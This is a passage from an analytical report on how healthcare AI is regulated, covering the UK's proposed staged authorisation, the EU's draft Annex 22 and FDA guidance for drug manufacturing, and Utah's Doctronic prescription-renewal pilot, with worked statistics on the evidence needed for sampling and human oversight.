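The groups were much closer on monitoring, with between 61% and 68% of each considering post-market surveillance insufficient. A company can believe without contradiction that approval is too hard to get and that products aren't monitored well enough afterwards. Makers could therefore get easier entry in exchange for closer monitoring.

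Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent the country. The government also cites the more than 12,000 people who contributed to the Commission's work. Nearly all of them were probably survey respondents, since the MHRA's summary of the Commission's research lists samples of 8,000 members of the public, 2,027 NHS staff and another 2,214 adults. Those surveys are a better guide to public opinion than the 761 responses, though most of their questions were about AI in general and few were about how to regulate it.

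### Staged authorisation, step by step

The Commission proposes staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain.

A new product would go first to healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. They would use it under close supervision, tight limits and additional risk controls while gathering evidence on its safety and performance with real patients. If the evidence was good enough, the product would receive fuller authorisation.

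A product that performed poorly under supervision would not receive full authorisation. But the government has promised only to explore this route, so the MHRA still has to decide how much evidence a maker needs before the product is used on patients, and what counts as a pass. It also has to decide who can halt a trial, whether the maker may retrain the software and try again, and who contacts patients whose results may have been wrong.

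Suppose three hospitals try out new chest X-ray software, with a radiologist reading every film. Each hospital takes 20,000 films a year, and 1% show a nodule that needs follow-up, so after a year the hospitals have 600 such cases in total. If the software found 540 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 92%.

That is precise enough for most purposes. But an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the patients would contribute only 30 cases. If the software found 27 of those, the interval would run from about 74% to 97%, and the MHRA could not tell whether the software worked much worse for that group. The Commission treats health equity as a critical part of safety, so the first stage may have to last longer, or include hospitals chosen for the patients they serve.

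Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. The software missed 60 nodules. If the supervising radiologists caught 80% of these, 12 patients went home with a missed nodule. After full authorisation, radiologists with less time and more trust in the software might catch only 30%, and 42 patients in every 600 would go home with a missed nodule, even though the software was as good as before.

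| Per 600 patients with a nodule | Supervised stage | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the software | 60 | 60 |
| Of those, caught by radiologists | 48 | 18 |
| Missed by both | 12 | 42 |

The hospitals would therefore need to record the software's result separately from the final report. The MHRA would also need to check again after supervision is relaxed, because the first stage cannot show how well radiologists catch errors when nobody is watching them closely.

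Hospitals that qualify for the first stage will tend to have good data systems and staff who know about AI, which later buyers may lack. Before granting full authorisation, the MHRA could widen use gradually and include some less prepared hospitals, as long as those hospitals had extra support. Utah already runs a broadly similar scheme, which reduces human review of AI prescription renewals in phases.

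Patients have reason to be wary of staged authorisation. The MHRA says it would give them "world-first access to promising new models", but in the Commission's surveys, people consistently put safety, evidence and human checks ahead of speed. Focus group participants wanted rigorous validation before use as well as active surveillance afterwards. One member of the public wrote to the Commission that "the race to be seen as the first" should not motivate health technology companies.

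Supporters can reply that the first stage limits how many patients face an unproven product, that a radiologist sees every case, and that a product which passes a conventional assessment may get less scrutiny in its first months than one under supervised use. These points are convincing if staged authorisation is added to a proper review before first use. If it replaces part of that review, Britain would be making the same exchange that the FDA has been considering for generative AI.

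### Changes, performance reports and fines

The Commission concluded that it will become impractical to identify and check every change to an AI device before sale, and found that current rules do not make it easy for companies to keep their models up to date. It therefore wants the MHRA to let makers plan changes and get them authorised in advance, much as American change plans do. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026.

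More regular performance reporting would help the MHRA spot drift. If a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 84%, each missed case may look ordinary, but comparing quarterly figures could show the decline. The Commission wants processes for manufacturers to report falling performance and emerging risks.

It also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. Some professionals did not know that the scheme covers AI devices, and others told the Commission that workload discourages reporting. The trade association techUK held a discussion with eight organisations, most of them companies, where participants thought reports from clinicians were not enough on their own. They suggested building logging into products and connecting reports to electronic health records.

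The public would be able to look up safety information on a particular device, including adverse incidents. Raw counts could mislead them, because a tool with 20 reports from a million uses has a much lower reported rate than one with two reports from 1,000 uses. The database would need to show how often people use each product. Even then, the rates would partly reflect how carefully hospitals look for and report problems.

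The Commission also recommends stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Without them, a company given early access could neglect the monitoring it promised. The AI Now Institute has warned that large companies may treat after-the-fact penalties as a cost of business, so the power to narrow or withdraw an authorisation would probably matter more than fines.

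### Sharing the work between maker, hospital and clinician

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on technology and society, convened a meeting of 18 legal, clinical and regulatory organisations. The view there was that, under current practice, liability often falls on the clinician, who has little influence over a product's design or the conditions of its use. Participants in the techUK discussion used the term "liability sinks" for professionals who take the blame for errors that a product or a badly organised workplace helped to cause.

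The Commission proposes a shared-responsibility model. Contracts between makers and healthcare providers would set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. Providers would assess their own readiness with a toolbox from the health departments, set up the necessary governance, and share their methods in return for access to a collection of other providers' practices. Clinicians would continue to use their professional judgement, with better information about the products.

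For the X-ray software, a contract might require the company to warn hospitals before each update and the hospital to send back final diagnoses every quarter. It could also say who pays for an investigation when the two disagree. A radiologist who suspects a problem would then know whom to call and could cite a contractual obligation. But a contract can't give the radiologist more time per film unless the hospital commits to that.

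Nobody has settled who pays compensation when a patient is harmed. In each group that responded to the call for evidence, between 77% and 88% thought the law on liability insufficient or incomplete. Some respondents wanted the clinician to be liable, others the provider or the manufacturer. Companies at the techUK discussion were less keen on new legislation than on clearer guidance about where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins. Guidance would be quicker, but a court would not have to follow it. The Commission asked the health department to bring together organisations across the UK to make sure patients can seek redress.

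### What patients want from human oversight

Patients told the Commission that they wanted a clinician to check decisions involving AI. In an Ipsos poll in December 2025, people found every use of AI less acceptable when asked about it without human oversight, and acceptance fell most for higher-risk clinical tasks. They were least willing to accept AI that decides which patients to see first. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants ranked accuracy highest and called human oversight a critical condition for using AI.

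In focus groups, people described the oversight they want. The charity coalition National Voices spoke to 26 people whom consultations often miss. They wanted plain explanations, the ability to speak to a person, and a way to opt out. Unpaid carers asked for clear benchmarks, professional oversight and a way to stop a system. People with a learning disability set firm limits on high-stakes decisions. These groups are too small to represent the whole population, but they show that patients expect oversight to involve more than a signature on a report.

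Clinicians support human oversight too, but doubt their employers will make it possible. The MHRA heard from 117 participants in professional bodies and provider organisations. They warned that staff under time pressure may trust AI too much, that junior staff may not feel safe challenging it, and that trainees who rely on it may never develop the judgement to spot its errors. They also complained that organisations too often treat governance as a one-off activity.

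The Commission mostly proposes improving the conditions in which people oversee AI, through training, clear responsibilities, better-designed products and information about the products' limits. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who chaired its technology group, wants developers to be honest about uncertainty so that clinicians can judge when to question an output. None of these steps directly measures how often clinicians question outputs, or whether they do so at all.

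A more practical suggestion from the techUK discussion was to collect data on how clinicians rely on a product. Besides logging how often radiologists overrule the X-ray software, a hospital could record how long they look at films the software has left unmarked. If the MHRA included such data in regular performance reports, the data would partly supply the measure of effectiveness that the EU's Article 14 lacks. Clinicians might object to being monitored, so hospitals would do better to report the data by department than by name.

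### The AI Airlock as a trial run

The MHRA has been testing parts of this approach in the AI Airlock since spring 2024. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies and regulators try out new products and methods before anyone writes general rules. A pilot ran until March 2025 and a second phase until March 2026, with help from approved bodies, the health department and the NHS.

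The second phase worked on three unresolved problems: how to keep an evolving product within its intended purpose, how to combine change plans with post-market surveillance, and how to assess AI that analyses samples such as blood. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate real-world performance, and that monitoring should complement the evidence gathered before sale. Over both phases, the MHRA also found that effective regulation needs attention to human factors and that responsibilities over a product's life are not clearly defined.

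These results support the Commission's diagnosis, although the MHRA, which ran the programme, also wants a larger role in monitoring. They show why monitoring is needed more clearly than how an ordinary hospital could do it cheaply. The third phase is supposed to provide that practical guidance. It focuses on surveillance after sale and opened for applications alongside the government's response, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The draft guidance on changes is due by December, so it can't use the results of a trial that started recruiting companies in October.

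### Law, promises and money

Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists some of the government's next steps, few of which have any legal force yet.

| Measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Makers monitor devices and report serious incidents | Law in Great Britain since June 2025 |
| Draft guidance on changes to AI devices | Promised by December 2026 |
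| Consultation on which AI counts as a device, and in which class | Promised for 2027; changing the classes would need new regulations |
| Plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations | Promised by spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will explore it |
| New fines and enforcement powers | Accepted; likely to need legislation |
| Readiness and monitoring in hospitals | Accepted; needs staff, data systems and money |

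Industry mainly worries that new duties will be added to the old ones. One company organisation told the Commission that a risk-based approach was essential to keep down the cost of compliance. ABHI, the trade body for health technology companies, welcomed the final report's emphasis on predictability. The Commission replies that low-risk products should face lighter rules, and that authorised changes and staged entry would save companies time. A small company may still struggle to pay for continuous monitoring before it has many customers. Shared facilities would help, and the Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* called for national platforms to test algorithms independently, with common benchmark datasets.

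The MHRA may also reduce its own review of some products. Its strategy for the years to 2030 includes wider use of approvals by trusted foreign regulators such as the FDA, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). This would spare companies a duplicate assessment, but it would also admit devices that the FDA cleared by comparison with older ones, without testing how British staff use them. British hospitals would then have to find more of the problems through their own monitoring.

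Patient-safety bodies generally support the plan but stress that no single organisation can carry it out. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English health care, made this point in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. It also wants patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), adds that rules can require transparency or responsibility, but habits that develop on wards will influence how staff use AI.

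Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the charity that did much of the Commission's research. She thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Suppose a hospital runs 30 AI tools and a clinician re-checks 100 cases for each tool every month, at five minutes a case. That takes 250 hours a month, or more than one and a half full-time clinicians. Automatic logging could cut this considerably, and low-risk tools would need fewer checks. But someone would still have to investigate the warning signs, and in most hospitals that person already has a full list of patients.

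## Drug development and manufacturing: keeping the model fixed

A drug factory, unlike most hospitals, already employs people whose job is to investigate warning signs. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines to a consistent standard, requires a company to show that a process works before relying on it, to keep records of how it runs, and to assess changes. European regulators want to apply the same discipline to AI. Their first proposal would exclude models that keep changing from important decisions.

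The proposal is Annex 22, a six-page draft addition to the EU's GMP guidelines. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates from many countries. The consultation opened on 7 July 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). It closed that October.

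EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors would send the text to the European Commission in the last quarter of that year. By June, the expected publication date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. Annex 22 was still a draft in November 2026.

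The annex matters partly because most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

### Which models the draft allows, and why

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine learning in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). Companies should not use generative AI for critical work, but they may use it elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

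The draft doesn't explain these exclusions, but they fit the way factories validate equipment. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes validation as a claim about continuity. An earlier test is still good evidence only if the system remains close enough to the one the company tested. If a model learns from every batch, the test becomes weaker evidence with each one.

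Drapeau points out that a drug company using a generative model can't prove that its test cases were absent from the training data, which another company collected from the web. The model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached that answer, and a high probability for the next word doesn't mean the statement is true. The supplier may also change the model without the factory noticing.

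Repeatability is a weaker reason for the exclusions. Engineers can often make a language model repeat its answers by freezing it and switching off random sampling, but the draft would still exclude it. Determinism also guarantees the same output only when the input is identical. Two photographs of the same vial always differ slightly, so a deterministic model could accept the vial in one and reject it in the other.

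### A model that inspects vials

Suppose a company fills glass vials with an injectable drug and wants a camera and a model to replace the people who check the vials for defects. Under the draft, an expert in the process first takes responsibility for a detailed description of the model's task. The description covers common and rare variations in the vials and, where relevant, divides them into subgroups, for instance by type of defect.

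The expert then sets the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the inspectors it replaces, so the company has to know how well they do. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. Vial inspection is one of the easier processes to measure, because a company can give its inspectors a set of vials with known defects and count how many they find. Here is one possible result for 1,000 defective vials.

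| Defect | Vials | Found by inspectors | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in the liquid | 600 | 480 | 516 |
| Cracked glass | 300 | 285 | 294 |
| Loose seals | 100 | 97 | 80 |
| All defects | 1,000 | 862 | 890 |

The model finds more defects overall, but it misses 20 loose seals, compared with the inspectors' three, and a loose seal can let bacteria into an injection. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups but does not explicitly require the model to match the old process in every one. A company that set only an overall target could therefore approve this model.

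The test data must be representative, correctly labelled and large enough for adequate statistical confidence, both overall and in each subgroup. To show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 95% of cracked vials, the company could test it on 59 cracked vials and allow no misses. But a model with a true detection rate of 98% would fail that test about 70% of the time. With 181 cracked vials and up to four misses allowed, the same model would pass about 70% of the time.

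If one vial in 5,000 is cracked, the company would have to go through about 900,000 vials to collect 181 cracked ones. It generally can't reuse vials from training, because the draft requires independent test data. The draft also advises against generating test data with AI. The company might crack some vials on purpose, but then it would have to show that they resemble the ones that break on the production line.

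Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small for that, they may do so only alongside a colleague who has not had access. The company must also review which features influenced the model's decisions. A heat map might show that the model recognises cracked vials by a reflection on the label, which would not work with a different label. If the model's confidence in a result is very low, the company should consider having it mark the vial "undecided".

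Once the model is running, change control applies to the whole process. If the company switches to another glass supplier, it must assess whether to retest the model, and must fully justify any decision not to. This is stricter than the AI Act, under which a hospital can buy new X-ray machines without anyone having to reassess its software.

The company also has to monitor the model's performance and inputs regularly, although the draft sets no interval. One of the draft's examples is a deteriorating light. Suppose the model normally rejects 500 vials (1%) in a batch of 50,000, but rejects only 350 after a lamp dims. Chance alone would normally move the number by no more than about 45 either way, so something has probably changed. Better glass could also explain the drop, and the company could check whether the model is at fault by running some known defective vials past the camera.

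The company can still improve the model by retraining it, testing the new version and freezing that one. It approves its own test plan, and the draft doesn't call for a regulator to approve each version. It keeps the results, the test data and, where relevant, the vials, so inspectors can examine them later. Oversight depends a lot on how honestly the company applies its own tests, as it does with an American change plan for a medical device.

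### When a person's check replaces some of the testing

The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then write that person's responsibilities into the description of intended use, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk and on how well the company tested the model, the person may have to review or test every output.

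In the vial factory, an inspector might look at every vial after the model has checked it. The company could add 100 vials with known defects to the line over a month. If the inspector catches 90 in the first month and 72 of another 100 in the sixth, the later result has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 81%, so the drop is hard to dismiss as bad luck. The company would then have to retrain the inspector, slow the line or test the model more thoroughly.

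This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which has no such check on the overseers. However, the draft expressly requires monitoring of the person only where the company has reduced its testing of the model. An inspector who works alongside a fully tested model could become just as inattentive.

Conscientious reviewers can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's tool for rating the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. A periodic review then found that the tool had never rated one site's deviations higher than medium.

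The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing, even to some deviations that deserved a high rating. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site whose data it wasn't trained on. Bhandari sells compliance advice, and this is a single case, but it shows why a company needs to review results in bulk even if somebody checks each one.

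### Drug development: judging a model for one purpose

Companies also use AI to produce or analyse the evidence for a drug, for instance by predicting which trial participants are at risk of a side effect. Such a model may only have to work for one study. EMA reviewed 1,342 comments before publishing its final position on this in a September 2024 reflection paper on AI across the life of a medicine, according to Citeline's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments*.

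Under the reflection paper, a company running a trial to confirm that a drug works should lock its models and data-processing methods before it opens the dataset, because otherwise it could adjust them until the drug looked effective. EMA treats results from later, unplanned changes as exploratory. The paper is more flexible about safety monitoring after approval and allows a model to keep learning, provided the company validates it and tracks its performance. A model frozen at launch could miss side effects that appear later.

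The EMA is preparing more detailed guidance on AI in safety monitoring and plans to consult on it in 2027. In early survey results, regulators and companies ranked human oversight as the most critical topic for the guidance to cover, according to the agency's June minutes.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications covers how to assess whether a model's output is credible enough for a particular role, called the context of use. It doesn't divide models into permitted and excluded types. It also doesn't cover drug discovery, or office tasks that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or study reliability. In one of its examples, a model uses camera images to check whether each vial contains the right volume.

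| The FDA's seven steps | What they could mean for the fill-volume model |
|---|---|
| Define the question | Do the vials contain the stated volume? |
| Define the context of use | The model checks every vial, and staff still measure a sample from each batch |
| Assess the model's risk | A wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose, but the model is not the only check |
| Plan how to establish credibility | The company chooses tests and pass marks that suit the risk |
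| Carry out the plan | The company runs the tests |
| Document the results | The company records them, including any departures from the plan |
| Decide whether the model is adequate | If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or revise its role |

The third step assesses risk by combining the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. A company can lower the risk by giving the model less influence. In the FDA's clinical example, a model alone decides which participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both its influence and the possible harm are high, so the company would need much stronger evidence.

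The FDA accepts that some models will change during use, even without anyone intervening. It asks for a life-cycle maintenance plan that covers how and how often the company measures performance, and what triggers a retest. For manufacturing, the plan becomes part of the company's quality system, and the company may have to report some changes to the FDA. A manufacturer could propose a model that keeps learning to the FDA and argue that its controls are adequate, while the European draft rules out such models for critical work.

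### What passed from one text to the next

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten shared principles for using AI to develop and make medicines. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies them to evidence from laboratory studies, trials, manufacturing and monitoring after sale. According to McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, the principles indicate what both regulators will probably require later, though they are not formal guidance.

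Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four principles as human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to standards and a clear context of use. The EMA had already asked for a human-centric approach in its reflection paper, and had tied a model's risk to its context and influence. The FDA had built context and influence into its seven steps, drawing on a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The shared wording therefore doesn't prove that one agency copied the other.

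The texts also take a life-cycle approach. Annex 22 requires regular monitoring of a fixed model, the FDA draft requires a maintenance plan, and the joint principles call for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation. Annex 22 uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems that adapt after deployment, but excludes those systems from critical work. The joint principles do not repeat that exclusion.

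The EMA plans to align Annex 22 with its forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice. It has also been working with the FDA on a glossary of about 50 AI terms. A common vocabulary would help companies that sell in both markets, but they could still face different rules for the same model.

### Industry's objection and the regulators' answer

Many companies want manufacturing rules to be more like the FDA's approach. In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference that commenters on Annex 22 argued that guidance should not ban a technology such as large language models outright. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is and what controls are in place. For example, a model that suggests old deviation reports for an investigator to read is easier to supervise than one that decides whether to release a batch.

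Drapeau adds that factories already manage their staff, who are a highly variable component. To test sterile filling, a factory runs the process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug and checks whether microbes grow. The run tests the room, the equipment and the operators together. Drapeau would qualify AI in a similar way, by testing whether a particular person can do a particular task with a particular version of the system. A new version, task or person would need another review.

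He concedes that this is harder with AI than with sterile filling. Operators can watch what they are doing, while a reviewer sees only a finished text that may be wrong but sound confident. He proposes testing whether reviewers catch specific errors, such as an invented reference when they are under time pressure. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit, so the human check failed before reviewers' skill at spotting errors mattered.

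The European regulators have been willing to reconsider. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell that the drafters would decide whether the text could stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider their effect on patients and products (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026). On 30 June 2026 EMA held a workshop on the question. Representatives of three industry and professional associations led all six topics, including human oversight, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). The drafting group was to review their contributions in private the next day.

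In its questions for the workshop, published in *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asks for evidence that guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) work, and asks how they would stay effective as a model changes. It also asks whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If the final annex allows models that learn in use, it will have to define what counts as a change to one, because the draft's change control is based on a model that has stopped changing.

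## Utah: AI prescription renewals and shrinking human review

Utah is trying an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors check everything it does at first, then check less as evidence of safety builds up. By contrast, the EU's draft rules for drug factories let a company test a model less thoroughly if a person checks its results. Utah announced the scheme on 6 January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The service had gone live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

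State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The terms of Doctronic's exemption are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is still labeled a draft.

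### What the agreement allows

The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, ranging from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

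A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to the patient's pharmacy. A doctor takes over if the case is complex, the information conflicts or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

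Doctors' review of the system's own decisions shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Press accounts differ from these terms. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and 10% after that. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so Fortune's version would require 2,250 reviews before advance checks ended for all of them. The signed text requires reviews for 250 patients in total.

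The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. The state has said only that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The count does not restart when the company changes the system, even though regular updates are expected under the agreement.

### A gate made of doctors

Doctors in Utah check every AI prescription renewal only at first, whereas such checks are usually permanent, as with British X-ray reports. The Utah doctors' checks protect the first patients and provide the evidence for ending full review, after which sampled review continues for as long as the scheme runs. This is a third option alongside approving a system once and requiring continuous human oversight. Britain's proposed staged authorisation would also start with supervised use, but Utah has already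 fixed the number of patients in each phase.

The advantages of this approach are that the evidence comes from actual requests and that doctors protect patients while it accumulates. But the test is much less rigorous than the IDx-DR trial, in which an outside reading centre graded 819 patients using better images than the AI had. In Utah, the company's own doctors assess 250 patients, mostly from information the AI has collected.

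### What 250 clean reviews can show

Suppose the doctors find no serious error in the first 250 renewals, counting one per patient. If the system makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance that n renewals contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

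| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After phase one, the true error rate could therefore still be about one in 83. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Over 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 20. A system with that lower rate would have a more than 75% chance of completing phase one without an error.

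Phase two helps a lot if doctors review all 1,000 patients. But *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Fierce Healthcare's interview with the company's founders, described that phase as a check of 10% of cases. That would add 100 reviews and lower the highest compatible rate only to about 0.9%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate for a dangerous group of drugs. If 4% of patients take a blood thinner or a related drug, the first 250 patients will include about ten who do. Even if reviewers find no errors in those ten cases, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26%, so it matters a great deal whether the 250 reviews are required overall or for each drug class.

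All these figures assume that the doctors catch every error they review. If they caught only 70%, perhaps because of automation bias, the 1.2% would become 1.7%.

Sampling catches common problems well. Suppose that in phase three the system handles 10,000 renewals a month, and doctors would disagree with 3% of them. A 5% sample would contain about 15 disagreements. If an update doubled the rate, the sample would contain about 30, which is too many to attribute to chance.

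Sampling can easily miss rare harms. If ten of the month's renewals contain a serious error, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Even when doctors find one, the patient may already be taking the drug, and the other nine are probably outside the sample. It would make more sense to keep reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest.

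### Reports and liability

Each month Doctronic must tell the state how many renewals its AI approved and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. It must also supply random excerpts from cases and report complaints and any harm it learns of. Relying on Doctronic to learn of harm is a weak point in phase three, because a patient who starts bleeding may go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of the company.

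The Office can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it has no numerical threshold for cancelling it or for again requiring doctors to review renewals before they go to the pharmacy.

Under the agreement, patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies. The licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

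In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to a limit on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment, which exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

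### The first results

Utah published results from the first five months in May. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reported look like this.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
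| Passed the case to a doctor (280) | Right to do so | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

Doctors therefore approved 97% of the recommended renewals, counting second opinions. But the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

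The reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood pressure drug last month and the patient forgets to mention it. The dispensing record may still show the prescription as active, so the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal, and the error would count as a success because they agreed.

In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The Office thought the safeguards would protect typical users, but admitted it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

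Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would spare doctors some needless work, but it would also make the system less cautious than the version they had reviewed. TechTarget quotes the state as saying that it would eventually like less overcaution but is not "rushing to see that happen".

Seven months after the announcement, the scheme was still in phase one. Doctronic nevertheless advertises in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* that the system has authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the Office granted its one allowed extension of up to 12 months. Less than three months of the original term remained for the two later phases, in which the system would work without advance checks.

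### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the scheme immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the Utah Academy of Family Physicians had also objected that the state was going ahead "without the necessary guardrails".

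The state refused the next day. It replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the scheme already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for phase one, but the Board's argument applies mainly to phase three, when most patients would get no doctor's reassessment at renewal. The state can't defend that phase by citing a doctor's review of every renewal, because it plans to end that review.

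A better defence is that ordinary renewals often get little reassessment either. The Office's memorandum describes covering doctors who approve queues of refill requests with limited review. It also notes that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. By one estimate it cites, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and missed medication causes harm too. Yet the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient in person, and that a full medical record matters most for long-term illness.

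The Office considered requiring access to such a record, or a free telehealth visit, before any renewal. It chose instead to require Doctronic to recommend one or the other and record why a patient declines. It reasoned in part that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. The same memorandum weakens that argument because it calls for laboratory results before the system releases certain blood thinners and within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone.

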